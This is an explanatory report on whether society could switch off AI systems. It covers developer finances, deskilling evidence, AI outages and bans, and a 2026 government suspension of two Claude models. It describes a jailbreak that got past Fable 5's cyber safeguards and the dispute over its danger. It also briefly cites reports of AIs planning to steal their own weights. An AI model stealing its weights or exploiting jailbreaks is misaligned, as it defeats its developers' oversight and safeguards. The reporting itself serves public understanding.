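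The total overstates the commitments Anthropic could not get out of. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), written when the total was slightly lower, reports that $213.8 billion of it was subject to conditions or termination rights. But the total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

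If Anthropic suspended every Claude model for a month, it would lose roughly $5.7 billion in revenue, based on its third-quarter rate, and still face bills averaging $5.9 billion a month, less whatever it could cancel. It could survive this, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion, enough to cover those bills for about 22 months. A more serious danger is that customers would leave during the suspension and not return. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that even a shortage of computing capacity could send customers to competitors.

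Withdrawing one faulty model would cost Anthropic much less than a general shutdown, because many customers would move to another Claude model and keep paying. The commitments therefore give Anthropic a strong reason to avoid a general shutdown but a weaker reason to keep any particular model.

*Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their revenue streams. It says that when their AIs planned to steal their own weights (the trained parameters), the companies found reasons to dismiss each incident. Companies do have a financial incentive to keep their AIs running, but the dismissals don't prove that they acted on it. Developers replied that the tests were contrived or that the AI was too incompetent to succeed, and someone with no financial stake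 could believe either.

Anthropic also has more legal freedom to give up revenue than an ordinary company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation and must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty permits a costly withdrawal but does not specify when the company must make one. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier AI on its own and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

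The financial stakes extend well beyond the developers. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. Financing is circular when, for example, a company invests in a customer that spends the money on the company's products. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank thinks these commitments could come under strain if investors came to expect less revenue from AI.

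The Bank was warning about financial stability and did not discuss switching off AI systems, but its warning gives governments a possible reason to hesitate before ordering a shutdown. An order to stop one model would mostly send its customers to rivals, so the industry's total revenue would change little. An order to stop a whole category of use, such as automated benefit decisions everywhere, would reduce the revenue that lenders are counting on. So although each supplier cares about its own sales, investors and lenders have a stake in automation as a whole. It is uncertain how much damage such an order would do. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November, yet the Bank found only limited effects on other markets.

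### Competition can make leaving cheaper

None of these commitments obliges a customer to stay. The headline of Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) adds that the company's customers "can walk at any time". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that companies were having second thoughts about their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said that some open-source models were just as good. These reports show interest in leaving more than completed departures, but a supplier would have little to fear from cheaper models if it expected its customers to be trapped.

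Standard interfaces, which are agreed forms in which one program sends requests to another, make it easier for customers to leave a supplier. If several suppliers accept the same form, engineers can redirect requests to a new model without rebuilding every connection, though they still have to test the model and reset thresholds. Suppose this slows the growth of the office's switching cost from £3 million to £1 million a year. After three years S is £5 million instead of £11 million. Removing the system is then worthwhile again, because S is less than the £8 million of harm that removal avoids.

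That calculation holds only if the new model lacks the old one's fault. It also applies only to replacing one model with another, since a standard interface doesn't help the office recruit 48 caseworkers or restore the notes they would need. Competition also favours switching models over returning to caseworkers. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that the owner of a better product can attract customers by selling below cost at first, so a rival AI supplier may offer the office free migration or a cheap first year. An outsourcing firm that supplies caseworkers would struggle to match such a discount because it has to pay their salaries from the first day.

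## Do people lose the ability to do the work themselves?

To return to its old work, the benefits office would need to fill its 48 empty desks with people who can judge a claim. Automation can erode that ability even while staff are still employed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators. In a factory or power station, operators usually watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but these operators have had less practice than those who ran the plant by hand.

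Bainbridge writes that a practised operator changes a setting with a few actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. An unpractised operator overshoots and corrects too far, then cannot tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own handling. Lack of practice also weakens an operator's thinking, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

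The problem could go unnoticed in early automated plants because their supervisors had once run them by hand. Later supervisors would not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

The 12 caseworkers who handle appeals at the benefits office are better placed to keep their skills than someone watching dials, because they still judge difficult files every day. But the office no longer has any routine claims for recruits to learn on.

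### Losing a skill and never learning it

Deskilling can mean losing an ability through lack of practice or never acquiring it. A caseworker with 20 years' experience may get rusty, while someone who joins after automation may never learn to decide a claim. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title as the name for the newcomer's problem. 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026) relays a warning from Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, that doctors who forget how to reason may relearn it, but those who never learned may be unable to learn it later.

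Unwillingness is a separate problem. A caseworker may be perfectly able to decide claims by hand and still resign when told to do so.

Researchers can easily confuse deskilling with ordinary change over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect", which amounts to

λ = A – B

where A is how well people decide without help after a period of using AI, and B is how well the same people would have decided without help if they had never used it. A negative λ means deskilling. Nobody can observe B directly, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison group or from earlier performance. Earlier performance is a poor guide for trainees. If a trainee's unaided score stays level for a year in which practice would have raised it, λ is negative even though the score never fell.

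### Did AI make experienced doctors worse?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The centres then switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4%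 to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

Something other than lost skill might explain the fall in adenoma detection. The study was observational, and the patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. However, Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed appointments for other patients, and the centres performed almost twice as many of these examinations after the tool arrived as before. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not adjust for haste. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticism and adds that the number of adenomas per examination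 and the detection of advanced ones did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill.

Another of the study's results is a reason for caution about attributing the decline to deskilling. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below their rate before the AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but it could also be due to busier clinics or lower-risk patients. Either would reduce detection both with and without AI, whereas deskilling most obviously explains the fall without AI.

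A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The results are also statistically consistent with a fall to about 23%, so the trial is stronger evidence against a large loss of skill than against a small one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

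Among seven less experienced doctors, detection rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Some of these doctors performed only a few examinations in the last phase, and when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor performed each examination, the rates before and after AI were practically the same. But the examinations after AI took place on average 17 months later than those before it. These doctors might have improved over that time without AI, so an unchanged rate does not rule out a negative λ.

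*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In unaided examinations, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, while weaker ones stayed about the same. The Japanese study has the same difficulty with time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Doctors worry about deskilling more than this evidence can justify. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

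### Students and programmers who learn with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned learners to use it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in the journal PNAS, reports one such experiment in a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which gave hints prepared by teachers but not the answers.

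Both AI groups did better during practice. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that when they lost access, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The tutor version largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues think the GPT Base students had used it as a "crutch" to get through the exercises without doing the thinking they were meant to teach. The students were still learning the material, so the experiment shows a failure to acquire a skill and provides little evidence about whether a mathematics teacher who used GPT Base would get worse.

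Adults show a similar effect after a few minutes of using a chatbot. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without a chatbot, which the researchers then removed without warning. On the next three problems, those who had used the chatbot got 57% right, against 74% for the others, and skipped more problems.

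But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the chatbot may have helped some weak participants pass that test. They repeated the experiment, this time testing people before anyone had AI. This gave a better estimate of the gap, which shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%) among 585 people. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

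How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. The 61% who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked without AI. Liu and colleagues caution that participants chose how to use it, so people inclined to ask for answers may also be more inclined to give up. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same limitation. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The study also found that people's scores while using AI overstated how well they would do without it, so managers who judge staff by their AI-assisted work may overestimate what they can do alone.

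The most relevant experiment on work is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The researchers gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. They were also not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

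The gap was widest in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI hit more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. This is a problem for anyone who expects staff to supervise AI, since supervisors mostly need to spot errors. Within the AI group, people who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations averaged 65% or more. However, each pattern of use involved only two to seven people, so these differences may not replicate. The assistant also used a 2024 model, GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect newer agents, which need fewer questions from the user, to reduce learning further, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

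All these sessions were short, and fifteen minutes with a chatbot cannot erase an ability built over ten years. The experiments mainly measure the practice that people missed. It is uncertain whether missed practice adds up over years of work, though it is hard to see how a recruit who delegates every task would catch up.

In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), experienced programmers reported reading documentation and stepping through code with a debugger less when they worked with AI. They reported almost no change in how often they solved hard problems independently. If that is accurate, they are still practising the ability that would be hardest to replace, but people are not always good judges of how much help they had.

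### Programmers who refuse to work without AI

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered unwillingness to work without AI while trying to measure productivity. Its earlier study had found experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. To see whether newer tools had changed this, METR began another experiment in August 2025 and gathered data from 57 programmers. The programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

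Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had barred AI. Other programmers declined to take part.

This makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. The whole list takes 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%. If the programmer withholds the two long tasks, the experiment will show no saving. METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for programmers from its earlier study and 4% for new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from zero, and METR thinks the true savings are probably larger.

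The same selection effect could hide deskilling. People who can no longer manage without AI have the most reason to avoid a study that takes it away, so those who take part may have lost the least skill.

The programmers' refusals don't show that they had lost any skill, since someone who estimates that a job would take 20 hours by hand presumably believes they can do it. Pay also mattered, because METR had cut it from $150 to $50 an hour. An employer has more influence over staff than a researcher has over volunteers, but that influence has limits. In the first trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. But workers don't always prefer automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch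 it to manual.

### What pilots forget

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step or noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse.

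Hand-flying can deteriorate too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach manually. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible, because a pilot can fly less precisely than a colleague and still fly safely.

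In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration began urging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, and guidance from 2022 also recommends regular practice. In simulator training, however, the agency requires airlines to have pilots practise manoeuvres such as slow flight and instrument arrivals by hand. Bajaj and Sakran want medical trainees to do something similar by regularly working through cases without AI, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

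Casner's results suggest that it matters which skills people practise. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but keeps the map display practises flying by hand more than navigating. Similarly, a caseworker at the benefits office does not practise judgement by typing the decision letter after reading the software's recommendation. To practise judgement, the caseworker would have to decide from the doctor's letters before seeing the recommendation.

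### Some skills may not be worth keeping

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he told an audience that they mostly don't need to, because better technology can deal with many of those complications (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). On this view, a fall in unaided performance may be no more worrying than the fall in mental arithmetic since the calculator.

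van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, make a more careful version of the argument. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may pay more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. The authors call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities they would need if the AI were absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling periods of work with it switched off. Budzyń and two colleagues, in their reply, describe the Polish study as a source of hypotheses and call for proper trials.

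Whether a skill is obsolete depends on what would replace the system if it failed. If the benefits office would always move to another supplier's software, it could let some manual skills lapse, though it would still need people who can recognise a bad decision. If staff might have to decide claims themselves again, for example because a court objected to automated refusals, the office needs those skills even if it hardly ever uses them. Chehade's surgeons could stop practising open surgery because another reliable way of handling complications had appeared.

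### How quickly does skill return?

*AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that the obvious remedy for a lost skill is to restore the missing practice, but there is little direct evidence on how much practice it takes. In the colonoscopy studies, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. But they did not measure unaided performance during the AI phase, so they cannot tell whether the doctors recovered or never got worse. Settling this would take repeated tests in the weeks after the AI is removed.

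Older research on memory and training gives some reason for optimism about people who once had the skill. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and timed how long it took to learn them again. After a month, relearning still took about a fifth less time than the original learning had. But forgetting can be severe. A 1998 review by the psychologist Winfred Arthur Jr. and colleagues found that after more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, with larger losses for mental tasks than for physical ones. Neither result is enough to estimate how many weeks a doctor or caseworker would need to relearn a skill.

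How quickly people recover a skill probably also depends on feedback, since Bainbridge held that people develop working knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it was right. A programmer finds out within seconds that the code has failed, and an endoscopist can check their findings against the laboratory's within days. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may learn of the mistake months later from a tribunal, or never, if the claimant doesn't appeal. The office could give staff who are out of practice faster feedback by having them decide old files whose correct outcome it already knows. Recruits who have never decided a claim would need much more, starting with an experienced caseworker to explain what they got wrong.

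## What happens when an AI service disappears overnight?

METR struggled to measure how programmers manage without AI because many refused to work without it. Sudden outages and bans avoid this problem, since people lose the service whether or not they would have volunteered. When an event outside researchers' control affects one group but not a similar one, economists call it a natural experiment, because researchers can compare the two groups.

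These events can reveal short-run dependence, which is how much work stops or gets worse in the first hours or days, but they are poor evidence about permanent removal. Suppose the benefits office's software fails for three hours. At 600 claims in an eight-hour day, 225 claims are late, and the software clears them that evening. If the software never came back, 480 claims would pile up every day, so a study of the outage would greatly understate the office's dependence. An outage can also overstate dependence. A programmer who loses a chatbot for two days may waste both days trying to get it back, but would soon settle into another way of working if it were gone for good.

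### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which was then four months old. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its model. OpenAI responded to the concerns, and Italians regained access in late April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France through their public activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Their method, called difference in differences, estimates

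effect = (Italy after – Italy before) – (comparison countries after – comparison countries before)

The second bracket removes changes common to all the countries, such as people winding down before Easter.

Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. That figure counts only "releases", finished versions of a program that others can download. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and used Tor, a network that hides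 a user's location, more. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time getting round the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's newer paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaces that one and reaches a different result. It uses data on more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison group, and compares four working days before the ban with four after it. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of programmers' output. But the chance that a programmer closed an "issue" (a logged bug or request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.42%.

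Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two business days they were about 10% more likely to record any output, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain shrank later in the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been giving novices code with errors they could not spot, but concede that it may simply have been a distraction.

The ban was also easy to get around. Italians could use a VPN or switch to Claude, Google's Bard, or GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology. So the study measures the effect of partly losing one new product for four working days. It is weak evidence about programmers today, whose AI tools can do far more.

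### What outages do to traders and their software

Outages are much more common than bans, so researchers can average over many of them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025) that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in shares of companies that had just published news. Some investors had apparently been using it to digest the news. A fall in trading is not necessarily a loss, however, since an investor may make the same trade later that day.

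Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, separates using AI to build software from running the finished software. Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services between January 2025 and October 2026, and matched it to records from Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see who installs a trading program and what it trades. Many of these programs profit from small price differences between exchanges, and their operators have to keep writing new ones.

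When the main AI coding services were disrupted for eight hours, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell by 33% that day and was 34% below normal two days later. On the third day after the disruption it was 23% above normal, perhaps because delayed work was coming through, though the rebound could be chance. Over the four days, releases were down by about 15%, with a confidence interval from almost no fall to 31%. Wu could not see which AI service each operator used, so the averages include operators the disruption did not affect.

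Trading programs that were already running continued as usual. They compete in milliseconds, and a cloud-based language model takes seconds to answer, so they cannot be querying one before each trade. The benefits office's tool queries its model about every claim, so it would stop at once. If the office had instead used AI to write a fixed set of rules, its software could keep applying them to claims during an outage, and only repairs and updates would have to wait.

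Workers may also keep some of what they gained from AI. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the agents kept their faster pace, which suggests they had learned from it. The Turkish students who used a chatbot as a crutch lost their gains when they no longer had it.

### Three services fail on one morning

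On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at the same time. The times below are in US Eastern Time and come from the companies' status records, as reported in eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

| Service | Problems began | Service restored | The company's explanation |
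|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:23 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | Found the cause and deployed a fix |
| Grok | 9:30 a.m. | 1:07 p.m. | Said it was investigating |
| ChatGPT | 10:43 a.m. | By 1:07 p.m. | A routing error |

All three services had problems at the same time for up to 93 minutes. Some users of Google's Gemini also reported failures, though eWeek notes that Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

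CircleID reports that the companies identified no shared cause and that their status records do not prove a common cloud or network failure. Claude's users saw "overloaded" errors, which point to a shortage of server capacity, while OpenAI blamed routing, so the failures may have been a coincidence. Users switching from one service could also have overloaded another, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Outsiders can rarely settle such questions, because 95% of the AI companies' status reports in Wu's registry give no root cause.

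The failures affected tools that people use for work, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write software, and the interface that other companies' programs use to call Claude. Duke University's IT office warned staff and students that ChatGPT, Codex and other applications relying on OpenAI's models might not work, then added that Claude was having problems too. These notices show who might have lost access but don't measure how much work stopped.

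Suppose the benefits office had used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its fallback. It would have switched at 9:23, decided claims for 80 minutes, and then lost ChatGPT as well. Grok was already down. An older Claude model would not have helped either, because the fault affected several generations, from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1. Switching suppliers protects an office only while another supplier is working and has room for new customers.

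Two AI companies will sometimes have disruptions at the same time, even if the causes are unrelated. Wu's registry lists 887 hours of disruption at OpenAI and 838 at Anthropic over almost 16,000 hours, or about 5.5% and 5.2% of the time, counting only incidents that affected developers and lasted between one hour and a day. If the failures were independent, both companies would be disrupted at once 0.29% of the time, or about 47 hours in 22 months. This is a rough estimate because many incidents affect only some models, and a shared weakness would increase the overlap. Among disruptions with a stated cause, 27% began with a cloud provider or other upstream supplier, and two AI companies may rent from the same one. An office that must keep deciding claims when both services are disrupted therefore needs a fallback that does not depend on the same suppliers, such as its own staff.

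### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer in a single evening. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They ran on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

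Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

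An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not meet that deadline. The formal order, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

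The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the models, under threat of civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg. The rule took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the rule also covered people such as a French engineer in Chicago on a temporary visa and many of Anthropic's own employees. The company could comply that evening only by stopping the models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not require it to cut off.

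Service returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" without a licence, citing "significant progress" in daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. These partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

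### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable 5 anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company made the weaker claim to Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and received no objection.

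Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model proof against every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard across the industry would therefore halt all new releases.

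By the end of June, Anthropic had disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had left out. Anthropic then tried the task on other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

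If these tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing business, and Moussouris had received the report from the company. But the claim is specific enough for a rival to check, whereas the government's letter contained no technical evidence.

The government may have worried less about what Amazon's researchers obtained than about what a better jailbreak could unlock. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats, because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, Haiku 4.5's ability to repeat the demonstration hardly matters, because jailbreaking it would unlock much less. Anthropic answers that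 the technique only got Fable 5 to accept requests that are probably harmless, which it refuses as a safety margin, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a small breach was evidence that a large one could follow.

Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company and the government took over two weeks to agree on a remedy, so in practice Anthropic could meet the demand to fix the fault within 90 minutes only by withdrawing the model.

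### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions of export law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military-intelligence services. The department does this in an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often sent such letters to restrict semiconductor exports to China, but calls the breadth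 of this one unprecedented.

The order covers someone typing questions into Fable 5 only if the model counts as controlled "technology" and letting the person use it counts as "releasing" that technology. Letting a foreign national in the United States use the model would then be a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The deemed-export rule is well established, but applying it to the use of an AI model is new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

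Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The military-intelligence provision also applies to particular countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered citizens of every foreign country.

The government has two possible replies. The first is that access might amount to a gradual release, because a foreign company could ask a model enough questions to train a copy on the answers, a process called *distillation*. But under the regulations, giving a foreign national a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. The second reply is that the answers could be controlled technology if they contained information necessary for building a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch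 for Frontier AI*, considered this arguable and called the overall legal framework "facially plausible". Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which turned out to restrict the models and not any category of answer.

The objections look stronger based on the published text, and Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The order still stopped the service. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it ignored the order and a court upheld it, so it complied within five hours, far sooner than a court would normally settle a new question of export law.

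### What customers lost

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. The complaint called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A company seeking an emergency court order has to show irreparable harm, so it has good reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also reports that the loss weakened the cyber defences of US allies, without measuring by how much.

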